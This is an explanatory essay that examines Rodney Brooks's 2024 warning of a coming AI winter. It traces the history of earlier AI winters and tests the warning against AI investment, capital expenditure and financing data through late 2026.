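# Rodney Brooks's "Get your thick coats now" warning of another AI winter

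## What did Brooks write, and what is an AI winter?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. The phrase dates from the early 1980s and, depending on the historian, refers to one or two episodes since then or shortly before. On 1 January 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that another might be close. Excitement about AI was high at the time. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, had just brought large language models (LLMs, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) into politics, business and the daily news.

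Brooks had been an AI researcher since 1976. He directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and then the larger Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), from 1997 to 2007, according to his MIT CSAIL biography, *Rodney Brooks*. He also co-founded the robot companies iRobot (which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner), Rethink Robotics, and Robust AI, where he is chief technology officer.

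### The scorecard and the warning

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2024 January 01*, Brooks (2024) reviewed for the sixth time the forecasts he had made on 1 January 2018, which cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. To hold himself accountable, he has promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. In the original post, he complained that pundits who make wild predictions about AI bear "no responsibility for being right or wrong", and he attached explicit dates to his own predictions so that readers could check them.

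Brooks labels his predictions NET, BY or NIML. NET, "no earlier than", means that he expects the event not to happen before the given year. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. BY means that he expects the event by the given year, as with his forecast that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) was over. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, and he applied it to regular hyperloop service between two cities. Sometimes he gives both a NET and a BY date. He expected the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and in January 2024 he declared that LLMs were it. As the years pass, he colours each date to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and otherwise changes only the column of comments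 beside it.

Of the 43 rows in the three tables, four have only a BY date. Most of the others are predictions that something will not happen soon, which come out right if nothing happens. In the winter warning, by contrast, Brooks forecasts that something may happen soon, and to enter it in the tables he would have needed to commit to a BY date.

Brooks's warning is three sentences long and comes at the very end of his post, under the heading "Looking Forward". It begins, "Get your thick coats now." Brooks then wrote that "yet another AI winter" may be "just around the corner", and "perhaps even a full scale tech winter" too. He ended with "And it is going to be cold."

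"May" leaves open whether an AI winter will come, and "perhaps even" makes the tech winter more doubtful. The last sentence has no hedge, but it most naturally describes how severe a winter would be, not how likely one is. Brooks gives no year. "Just around the corner" suggests something near, though he used the same words earlier in the post for other people's belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the general abilities of a human mind) was about to arrive, a belief he called hubris.

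He also didn't define either kind of winter or give a reason for expecting one. The post's section on AI discusses hype, but the closing lines don't refer to it. The Closest rows in the tables are one on press stories about the end of deep learning and one on venture capitalists realizing, no earlier than 2021, that a start-up needs more than deep learning to pay off. Neither predicts a fall in funding. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists all the 2018 forecasts again in shortened tables, which still have no row for a winter and so no date for him to colour.

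### How the press reported it

In *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a Los Angeles Times column of 5 January, Hiltzik (2024) quoted all three sentences of Brooks's warning twice, near the top and at the end, and kept the word "may" both times. He presented them as part of a general lesson that technology takes longer than people expect, with periods of disappointment between achievements.

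Three days later, the popular science site IFLScience ran a stronger version, *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts* (Hale, 2024). The headline omits "may" and adds a year that Brooks never gave. The article quotes his full warning, including the hedge, but also reports that he "predicted that 2024 won't be a golden age for AI". The scorecard contains no such prediction. It mentions a "golden age" only in a remark about crewed spaceflight during 2023, which, Brooks wrote, "did not feel like a golden age."

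Brooks set no deadline in his warning, so it can't be scored at the end of 2024 the way a prediction of a winter in 2024 could.

### Where the phrase comes from

By writing "yet another", Brooks assumes that readers know about the earlier winters. The term is usually traced to a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. The field was then in a commercial boom built on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules that engineers get from human specialists. Governments were also spending on AI, through the Strategic Computing Initiative at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a rival Japanese programme called the Fifth Generation.

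Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the panel with a worst case set five years ahead. In it, the Pentagon's programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not work, the Japanese government gives up on computing, every start-up fails, and the large companies lose interest. The backlash is so strong that "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. McDermott thought that both this scenario and a milder version of it were unlikely.

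The published transcript does not contain the account of an AI winter that popular histories often credit to the panel, in which pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Roger Schank of Yale, one of the speakers credited with the idea, told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried instead about the influence of big business. Companies such as Exxon, Xerox and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups and staffing many of them with people who had barely studied the subject. He predicted that the groups would produce less than their employers expected, or take longer. Company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and he thought big business had a large say in what the government considered "in" or "out".

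Some panelists did not accept that disappointment leads to cuts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University considered four kinds of false expectation among customers, such as the belief that every expert system would succeed or that a good one would never make mistakes. In each case, he thought the customer would end up better informed and keep paying, provided that a fair share of the systems proved useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected at most an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. DARPA's Ron Ohlander described possibilities between a continuing boom and total collapse, including a shakeout among companies and a retrenchment to the level of four or five years before. He expected the shakeout, with government money staying steady or growing.

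### The winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s

Events went against Ohlander fairly soon. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, DARPA abandoned its flagship effort to build an autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Its leadership then redirected computing research from AI towards high-performance numerical computing. The causes included disappointing results and the budget cuts of the Reagan years.

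Expert systems failed commercially because they cost too much to maintain. The best known was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into workable computer configurations. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989, as Haigh reports, the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems and their rules, and few other companies could afford that. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion a year in 1985. He adds that the makers of specialised AI workstations lost their market to cheaper general-purpose machines from companies such as Sun.

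Senator writes only that research funding and commercial investment shrank significantly. Haigh measures the slump in mentions of artificial intelligence rather than in dollars. In Google's large collection of English-language text, these mentions spiked in the 1980s and then dropped. By 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at the peak, and still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

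Haigh's claim that McDermott's catastrophe took place "just as described" seems a little strong, since several of the expert-system companies lingered for a decade or more. By Senator's account, Carnegie Group survived until a British firm bought it in 1998, and Intellicorp sold its assets only in 2019. The winter also wasn't worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Senator says the winter was over by the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades.

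Whether there was an earlier winter in the 1970s is disputed. The usual account begins in Britain, where in 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for the Science Research Council. Haigh explains in a companion column in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing its money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. In the same year the US Congress barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, which hurt the few American laboratories that had relied on its generous grants with few conditions. Speech recognition suffered too. A questioner at the 1984 panel recalled that a DARPA programme of 1970 to 1975 was judged a failure and that a "severe retrenchment" followed. Ohlander, who had the story second-hand, replied that the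 agency had given up the programme in favour of newer projects but had left most of its AI work intact.

As evidence against a general winter, Haigh cites the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of American computer scientists. SIGART grew from 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. References to AI in print also rose through the decade. Haigh suspects that the cuts get so much attention because they fell on the elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs.

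His figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not fall, but weaker evidence about funding, because a society can gain members while its best-known laboratories lose grants. Senator, writing later, still counts the years from the mid-1970s to 1980 as the first AI winter.

### How to recognise a winter

Put together, these accounts yield three signs:

- **A large fall in funding.** In the late 1980s both governments and companies pulled back. The end of a single programme, such as DARPA's speech project, would not be enough.
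- **A loss of interest.** Senator gives a useful list of symptoms: proposals avoid the term AI or use a synonym, companies shut down pilot projects, and articles appear on why the technology failed.
- **A duration of years.** Even on Senator's shorter dating the last winter ran from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. A bad year for technology shares, or a pause between two rounds of investment, does not qualify.

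All three were present in the late 1980s. In the 1970s, the first was present in some places for several years without the second, which is roughly what the historians are arguing about.

The list does not include failure of the technology. Senator notes that rule-based processing, the core of expert systems, survived in Oracle's databases and other ordinary business software, and that DARPA-funded work on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later ones. A winter is a decline in spending and attention, and it can follow a technology that works but does less, or costs more, than its buyers had hoped. A technology can also fall well short of its promoters' claims for years without a winter, as long as people keep paying for it.

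The term "tech winter" has no comparable history. The plainest reading of Brooks's phrase is a broad drop in funding across the technology industry, and a fall in AI funding might be part of that drop or trigger it.

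## Why did Brooks think a winter might be near?

Since Brooks gave no reason for his warning, readers have to piece one together. The best materials are the rest of the January 2024 post and a keynote he gave at MIT five weeks earlier, on 28 November 2023. They suggest an argument like this:

1. LLMs are useful, but they do not put anyone on the verge of AGI.
2. The excitement about them follows a hype cycle, in which expectations become inflated and then collapse into disappointment. AI has been through many of these.
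3. There are early signs that the excitement has peaked.
4. Investors have been rewarding exaggerated claims.
5. When the expectations fail, the money may go too, and that would be an AI winter.

Brooks makes the first three claims outright in the post. He comes close to the fourth, writing that brash young CEOs force "their own alternate facts" on eager investors and that making things up is rampant in AI. The fifth is an inference, because the post doesn't connect the end of hype to a loss of funding. Brooks made that connection a year later in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter he chaired for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He wrote that all hype bubbles eventually burst, and that over the decades this had led to AI winters in which funding dried up "for all of AI or for specific aspects of AI".

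### Useful, but not AGI

According to MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?*, Brooks told his audience at MIT that ChatGPT's abilities are not magic. He said the "conceit" was that generative AI would somehow lead to AGI, and added, "By itself, it is not." He thinks that in these episodes hype leads to hubris, hubris to conceit, and conceit to failure.

Brooks did concede in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, a write-up of part of the talk, that ChatGPT had challenged or broken some of his own arguments. He had long agreed with those who held that human language rests on experience of the physical world, so a program without that experience could not consistently seem human. ChatGPT managed it, at least if nobody probed it too deeply. He would even have to say that ChatGPT understands Chinese, according to an argument in his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*. He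 still thought that it didn't, and admitted that his old and new views were not coherent.

Brooks's admission that LLMs had just surprised him somewhat weakens the first step of his argument, because the surprise gave him reason to be less sure about what they could not do.

### Why people expect too much

Brooks had already attributed excessive expectations of AI to seven common errors in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He doesn't mention them in the January 2024 post, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* he blamed four of them for the hype about LLMs and humanoid robots.

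One mistake is to take performance for competence. When a person does one task well, we can usually guess what else that person can do. Someone who can tell us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer any questions. ChatGPT could answer these particular questions by 2023, so the example is dated. Brooks thinks people make the same mistake with LLMs when they assume that a program that talks about diseases like a doctor can diagnose them like one.

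People also treat what they cannot explain as magic. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not explain how it worked and so would not know its limits. Newton might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Nobody fully understands why LLMs work as well as they do, and Brooks thinks this tempts people to assume that LLMs have no limits either.

Brooks illustrates the assumption of exponential growth with a chart he once showed to sponsors of his MIT laboratory. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2003, and the capacity doubled every year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The growth stopped once customers could carry all their music with them. He argued in 2025 that people had seen large networks do much better than small ones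 and simply assumed that LLMs would keep improving as they grew.

The last of the four is to overestimate the speed of deployment, which is how fast a working technology spreads into ordinary use. Factories, even new ones, run on programmable logic controllers, which date from 1968. Engineers still program these controllers as if they were the networks of electromechanical relays that they replaced. When Brooks wrote about this in 2017, Tesla was advertising for full-time technicians to work on them.

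Slow deployment would probably contribute most to a winter, because investors who expect a return in two years may not wait ten. The other errors help explain why investors expected a return so soon.

### A familiar cycle, perhaps past its peak

Brooks has been describing this cycle for decades. *AI: great expectations* (Brooks, 2025) republished a magazine column he wrote in March 1988. In it, he said that expert systems had just entered "the bust side" of the cycle and that start-ups were already drawing up business plans for neural networks, which had been through an earlier round of excitement in the 1960s. He expected AI to continue this way, with bursts of great expectations "followed by more modest real successes".

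This pattern is milder than a winter. One fashion disappoints, leaves some useful tools behind, and gives way to the next. He does not mention a loss of funding across the field in the column, although the winter of the late 1980s was beginning as he wrote.

In the 2025 chapter, Brooks uses a version of the cycle from the research firm Gartner. A new technology triggers inflated expectations, which peak and fall into a "trough of disillusionment". Expectations then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's curve describes expectations, not funding, and it ends with people using the technology.

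In January 2024, Brooks wrote only that there were "initial signs that perhaps" LLMs had passed peak hype, and he didn't describe the signs. Gartner estimated in November 2024 that hype for generative AI had just begun to fall. If that is right, Brooks was most of a year early. The error isn't large, but it matters for a warning about something "just around the corner".

Brooks's evidence about investors is also thin, and he gives no figures for investment in LLMs. MIT News reported that, at MIT, he worried venture capital firms would swarm blindly towards whatever promised the highest margins. In the post he recommends a news story about Silicon Valley CEOs who had gone to jail for overhyping their businesses to the point of fraud. But in the passage he quotes from it, a financial adviser to start-ups says venture firms have lately been checking potential investments more carefully. This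 could mean money was getting tighter, or that the next bubble would be smaller.

### The collapse of Cruise

Brooks's main example in the post is about cars. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began selling rides in "driverless" taxis to the public in San Francisco in 2023. Brooks took almost forty of them and believed the cars were driving themselves.

In early October, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The car could not stop in time, and then dragged the person about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations.

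On 3 November, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied the next day that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4% of the time. He said the newspaper's intervention figure covered every request for help, including many that the car resolved before anyone looked. He also said he believed the staffing figure included people who cleaned and charged the cars.

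The two accounts are compatible. If a car averaged 12 miles per hour and asked for help every 2.5 to 5 miles, it would ask every 12 to 25 minutes, and 2 to 4% of that time is between 15 seconds and a minute.

Brooks thought either account showed that the cars were not driverless, which mattered because the business model was to run taxis without paying a human. He seems right that the cars were not driverless as advertised, but it is less clear that the remote help undermined the economics. If remote staff really helped only 2 to 4% of the time, one person could in principle serve 25 to 50 cars, as long as the requests never overlapped. Vogt said that Cruise had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle bursts of requests, and that a larger fleet would need fewer people per car.

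Cruise never got the chance to show this. GM had bought it for a reported $1 billion in 2016 and invested another $8.2 billion since 2017. Vogt resigned in November 2023, GM announced that it would cut spending by hundreds of millions of dollars, and in mid-December Cruise laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees. A year later GM closed the robotaxi programme, after nearly a decade and $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and cost of scaling up, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Brooks quotes in his 2025 scorecard.

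Brooks writes that the hubris about self-driving cars in 2017 was similar to the hubris in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards AGI. In 2017 he had collected industry forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive. The dates had passed for 17 of them, and all 17 were wrong. When he wrote the warning, he had just seen that an impressive self-driving technology needed hidden human help, and its owner had started to withdraw funding.

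Still, Cruise's failure was not a winter even for robotaxis. Its rival Waymo provided 4 million rides in 2024 and raised $5.6 billion to expand. Cruise's failure also owed more to one bad accident and one parent company's decision than a general loss of confidence would.

Other disappointments in the post may lie behind the phrase "full scale tech winter". Hyperloop One, which had planned to send passengers through evacuated tubes at hundreds of miles per hour, shut down on 31 December 2023, the day before Brooks published. He recalled that people had hyped the idea as much as they now hyped generative AI. Ford had cut its production of electric cars after losing $36,000 on each one it sold in the third quarter, and air taxi companies with multibillion-dollar valuations were still releasing videos of flights without passengers. Brooks never says that these add up to a tech winter, but they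 are the closest the post comes to giving a reason for one.

### What would an LLM bubble leave behind?

Brooks also pointed readers to Cory Doctorow's 2023 essay *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology critic, takes it for granted that AI is a bubble and asks what will remain when it bursts.

Brooks mainly contrasts the dot-com bust with the crypto bust. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, San Francisco had cheap offices, cheap servers, and many young people who had left university for internet jobs and learned to program at investors' expense. They went on to build things because they were useful or fun. He thinks the cryptocurrency bubble left little except a lot of bad digital art and some programmers who had learned the language Rust.

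Doctorow fears that the largest AI models will leave little behind, because they are expensive to run as well as to build. Even if someone bought a bankrupt company's model and servers for almost nothing, they would still have to pay for the electricity each query uses. The servers would stay on only if customers paid enough to cover that cost.

He doubts it. Many uses, such as making pictures for a role-playing game, can tolerate errors but bring in little money. Others, such as reading X-rays, could bring in a lot, but an error could be disastrous. A radiologist would therefore have to examine each image as carefully as before and then compare the result with the AI's. That makes radiology better but more expensive, whereas AI companies are promising their customers lower labour costs. He expects small models that run on ordinary hardware to survive, along with people's skills in statistics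 and machine learning. But the small models derive from the big ones, and he doesn't see where more capable small models would come from without the big ones.

Doctorow also cites Cruise, saying it had replaced each low-paid driver with 1.5 better-paid remote supervisors. His claim goes further than the newspaper report, which counted operations workers, and he leaves out Vogt's reply that the figure seemed to include cleaners.

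Even so, Doctorow explains why disappointment with LLMs might stop the funding, which Brooks does not do. If customers pay less than the models cost to run and replace, the companies need investors to make up the difference, and they could fail if those investors lost confidence. This argument depends on costs and revenues, but Doctorow doesn't estimate the total for either. He also doesn't say when the bubble will burst. In a June 2026 interview with Salon, *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he was still discussing what it would take to pop it.

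### Does hype lead to winter?

Two of the hype cycles on Brooks's list make the last step of the argument look doubtful. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and people declared that it was all over for humans. In 2011 IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and the company said a physician's assistant might be available in as little as 18 months. Brooks says, correctly, that the predicted end of doctors never came. But AI funding didn't collapse after either event. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, dates a dramatic increase in funding from about 2012.

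Deep Blue is the weaker example because, by some accounts, the slump that began in the late 1980s was still going on in 1997, and there was less money to lose. The promises made about Watson failed while the field as a whole grew.

A defender of Brooks could reply that these were demonstrations by one company, and that hardly anyone had invested heavily in them. Expert systems would then be a better comparison, because companies had invested heavily in those and did pull back. I think this is the best case for the warning, but it depends much less on hype than on how much money is at risk and how likely investors are to earn it back, which Brooks says little about.

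He could also use the word "winter" more broadly. His 2025 definition includes a loss of funding for only one part of AI, such as neural networks or robotics, and such winters have been more common than general ones. He might call it a winter if only LLMs lost their funding. Since LLMs attracted so much of the excitement in 2024, that might differ little in practice from a general winter.

Brooks's claim that LLMs won't deliver AGI is a serious threat to funding if customers and investors are paying for AGI. But LLMs can fall far short of AGI and still be worth the money to people who want help with writing and programming. At the 1984 panel, John McDermott made much the same point about buyers of expert systems, though too few of those systems proved worth their cost.

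Brooks's pattern gives good grounds to expect some disappointment with LLMs, but much weaker grounds to expect a winter, and it barely helps predict when one would come. In September 2017, Brooks wrote that people were overestimating AI, as they had in the 1960s and 1980s, and that some large companies might soon face "very bad blowback" from their marketing. More than six years later, he was still warning that a winter might come.

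Brooks's comparison with self-driving cars suggests a later date than "just around the corner". Cruise lost its permission to operate about six years after the hubris of 2017, and GM closed it after about seven. If LLMs followed the same timetable from 2023, comparable setbacks would come in 2029 or 2030.

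## What has happened to AI investment since January 2024?

AI investment has risen every year since Brooks's warning, and by a larger percentage each time. The table starts with 2023, the last full year before he wrote. Amounts are in billions of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, worldwide | 104.3 | 151.5 | 344.7 | not yet published |
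| US venture funding, total | 166.2 | 215.2 | 319.2 | 412.7 (first half) |
| AI's share of US venture funding | 42% | 54% | 65% | 86% (first half) |
| US venture funding outside AI | 95.6 | 99.4 | 110.2 | 56.8 (first half) |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 (forecast) |

### What the figures count

The first row comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The figures cover venture capital and other private financing worldwide for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out acquisitions, share listings and government funds, so they probably understate what China spends.

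The three venture rows cover start-ups of every kind, but only in the United States. They come from the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), written by analysts at the data company PitchBook. The funding outside AI is the *Monitor*'s total minus its figure for AI.

Capital expenditure is what companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Charles Fitzgerald has tracked it for a decade on his blog, Platformonomics. The 2023 figure comes from the July instalment of *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026), and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* (Platformonomics). The 2026 figure is the sum of the four companies' forecasts as of October, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

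This last series is broader than AI, since it includes the roughly $38 billion Amazon spent on its shops and warehouses in 2025. The companies don't disclose how much of the total goes to AI, as the research group Epoch AI points out, though they attribute most of the growth to it. Some of the changes in 2026 also have little to do with how much computing power the companies are buying. Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion because memory chips had become more expensive. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $15 billion in July because an accounting change moved some data centre leases out of capital expenditure, but its plans stayed the same.

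Adding the rows together would count some money more than once, because the same money can appear in several of them. A venture fund's investment in an American AI company counts in both the worldwide and the US figures. If the company spends that money renting computers from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys servers to meet the demand, much of it may appear again as capital expenditure.

The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the asset manager Vanguard, shows financial analysts' forecasts averaging about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The analysts therefore expect growth to stop fairly soon, but they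 don't expect a collapse.

### Brooks wrote at a low point

Funding had been falling for two years when Brooks published his warning. US venture funding outside AI fell 60%, from $237 billion in 2021 to $96 billion in 2023, while venture funding for AI fell 42%. Worldwide, private investment in AI fell 28% over those two years, according to Stanford HAI, and a wider measure that adds acquisitions, minority stakes and share listings fell 44%.

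The fall in US venture funding outside AI looks smaller when measured from the years before 2021, an exceptional year when interest rates were low and investors had plenty of cash. Funding outside AI averaged about $121 billion a year from 2018 to 2020, and the 2023 figure was around 21% below that.

Funding outside AI has stayed low. It grew by about 15% between 2023 and 2025 but was still less than half its 2021 level. Many companies from the earlier boom have gone years without new funding. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that 41% of unicorns, private start-ups valued at $1 billion or more, had not raised money since at least 2022. Existing shareholders who sell their stakes in start-ups that last raised money in 2021 have to accept a discount of 59.1% (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*).

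The closest thing to a tech winter was the fall in venture funding from 2021 to 2023, which had already happened when Brooks placed a winter "just around the corner". Total venture funding has risen every year since. PitchBook's Stanford and colleagues estimate that 5,674 American start-ups raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record.

The weakness outside AI also partly reflects how companies are labelled. If a start-up that would have counted as ordinary software in 2021 now describes itself as an AI company, its funding counts as AI investment instead. AI's share of venture funding therefore varies widely with the definition. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at 7% worldwide in 2023, 15% in 2024 and just over a quarter in 2025. The data company Crunchbase, which uses a broader definition, put it at about half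 in the third quarter of 2025. Both counts show rapid growth, but Crunchbase's leaves a smaller share for companies outside AI.

The large fall in AI funding in 2022 and 2023 wasn't an AI winter. ChatGPT came out in the middle of it, and interest in the field was growing rapidly by the end. A test of Brooks's warning based only on funding would have counted those two years as a winter.

### How far would spending have to fall?

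If yearly spending has grown by a factor of *k* since 2023, it would have to fall by a fraction 1 − 1/*k* to return to its 2023 level.

The midpoint of the 2026 forecast for the four companies' capital expenditure is $730 billion, compared with $155 billion in 2023, the year before Brooks's warning. That makes *k* about 4.7, so spending would have to fall 79% to return to its 2023 level. A 50% cut would leave it at $365 billion, more than in 2024 and over twice the 2023 level. A 70% cut would leave it at $219 billion, still about 40% above 2023. If spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, it would then have to fall about 85% to return to the 2023 level.

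The same calculation for worldwide private investment in AI gives a *k* of 3.3 by 2025 and a necessary fall of 70%. US venture funding for AI in the first half of 2026 was five times the total for 2023.

A severe crash could therefore ruin many start-ups and suppliers and still leave AI spending well above its level when Brooks gave his warning in January 2024. Such a crash could also be a real AI winter, because the winter of the late 1980s was a fall from a peak too, and a 50% cut that lasted for years would be a large fall in funding by any reasonable standard. But somebody who had stayed out of AI since January 2024 because of the warning would have missed a boom much larger than the bust.

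The four companies would also find it hard to cut that much quickly. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four and a half times its expected capital expenditure for 2026, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The commitments also cover inventory and energy and extend over several years. They would slow a fall in spending but make a fall in demand much more painful for Google.

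### Can customers pay for it?

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated, but this is becoming harder. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion somewhat overstates the underlying problem, because it partly reflected a European fine and the cost of building up a stock of its own AI chips to sell.

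AI companies are in a weaker position. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest sales scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

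In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing power from Oracle, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue, and Oracle is only one of its suppliers. Doctorow worried about this situation, in which AI companies can keep their servers on only while investors cover the gap between revenue and costs.

Still, two flat months are weak evidence that demand is running out, and the figures over a full year are much better. OpenAI's annualised revenue has roughly doubled since early 2026, when it was about $25 billion by estimates that Stanford HAI describes as directional rather than precise. Anthropic, its main rival, was already at $19 billion then.

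The cloud companies are growing too. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong cloud growth at Microsoft and Google's parent company in October. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also concluded from their results and Amazon's that AI demand was surging. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. In July it said it would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. Microsoft also said customers wanted more than it could supply.

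These companies have an interest in claiming a shortage, but it seems real, and that is a significant difference from the expert systems of the 1980s, which few companies could afford to maintain. But AI companies are among the cloud's largest customers. When OpenAI spends investors' money on computing, the payment counts as revenue for a cloud company and looks like evidence of demand, so cloud growth can't fully show whether end users will pay enough.

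Google's spending gives a rough upper estimate of how much AI customers would have to pay. Google put about 65% of its recent technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last longer. If the same split applied to all $730 billion of this year's spending, and the data centres lasted 25 years, the new assets would lose about $90 billion of their value each year for the first six years. Revenue would have to cover that loss, plus electricity and staff, and next year's purchases would add to the total. AI customers may not need to cover all of this, because some of the equipment replaces old machines or serves search, advertising and online shopping. Even so, the amount is large compared with OpenAI's $50 billion.

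Generative AI gives American users an estimated $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it, according to an estimate cited by Stanford HAI. But most of them use it free or nearly free, so little of that value becomes revenue that AI companies can spend on servers. Businesses do pay, but the financial software company Ramp found in October that spending per business was levelling off, according to the newsletter article *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026).

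### Market crash, credit crisis or winter?

Share prices, lending and AI funding can fall separately, and in December 2026 they are in rather different states. Newspapers nevertheless often treat a fall in AI shares as the start of an AI winter.

**A fall in share prices** doesn't directly take money from companies, so a company can lose a third of its market value and still build the data centres it had planned. In late November, the Bank of England noted some falls this autumn but said that prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). Amazon's October results also disappointed investors, but the company still planned to spend more. The biggest spenders on AI may not have the most inflated share prices. S&P Global (2026) finds that the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American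 companies, looks more expensive relative to its past, because investors expect AI to raise profits there.

**A credit crisis** would do more damage. Lenders would refuse to lend or charge more than borrowers could afford, and some borrowers would fail. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies are on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products.

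Meta has a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings once they are ready. Most of the cost therefore stays out of its capital expenditure. But in Louisiana it has also guaranteed the other investors' returns in case it doesn't renew the lease, so it has kept some of the risk.

Smaller borrowers are already in difficulty, but there is no general credit crisis. Dominguez reports that bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, yield 15%, while the technology newsletter Newcomer calculates that CoreWeave's business needs rates closer to 6%. Firmus, another data centre company, withdrew its share listing after aiming for a valuation of $30 billion. However, the data centre company Nscale has filed to list at $35 billion, and the largest companies can still borrow easily. When Google sold a 100-year bond,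 investors ordered ten times as much as was on offer.

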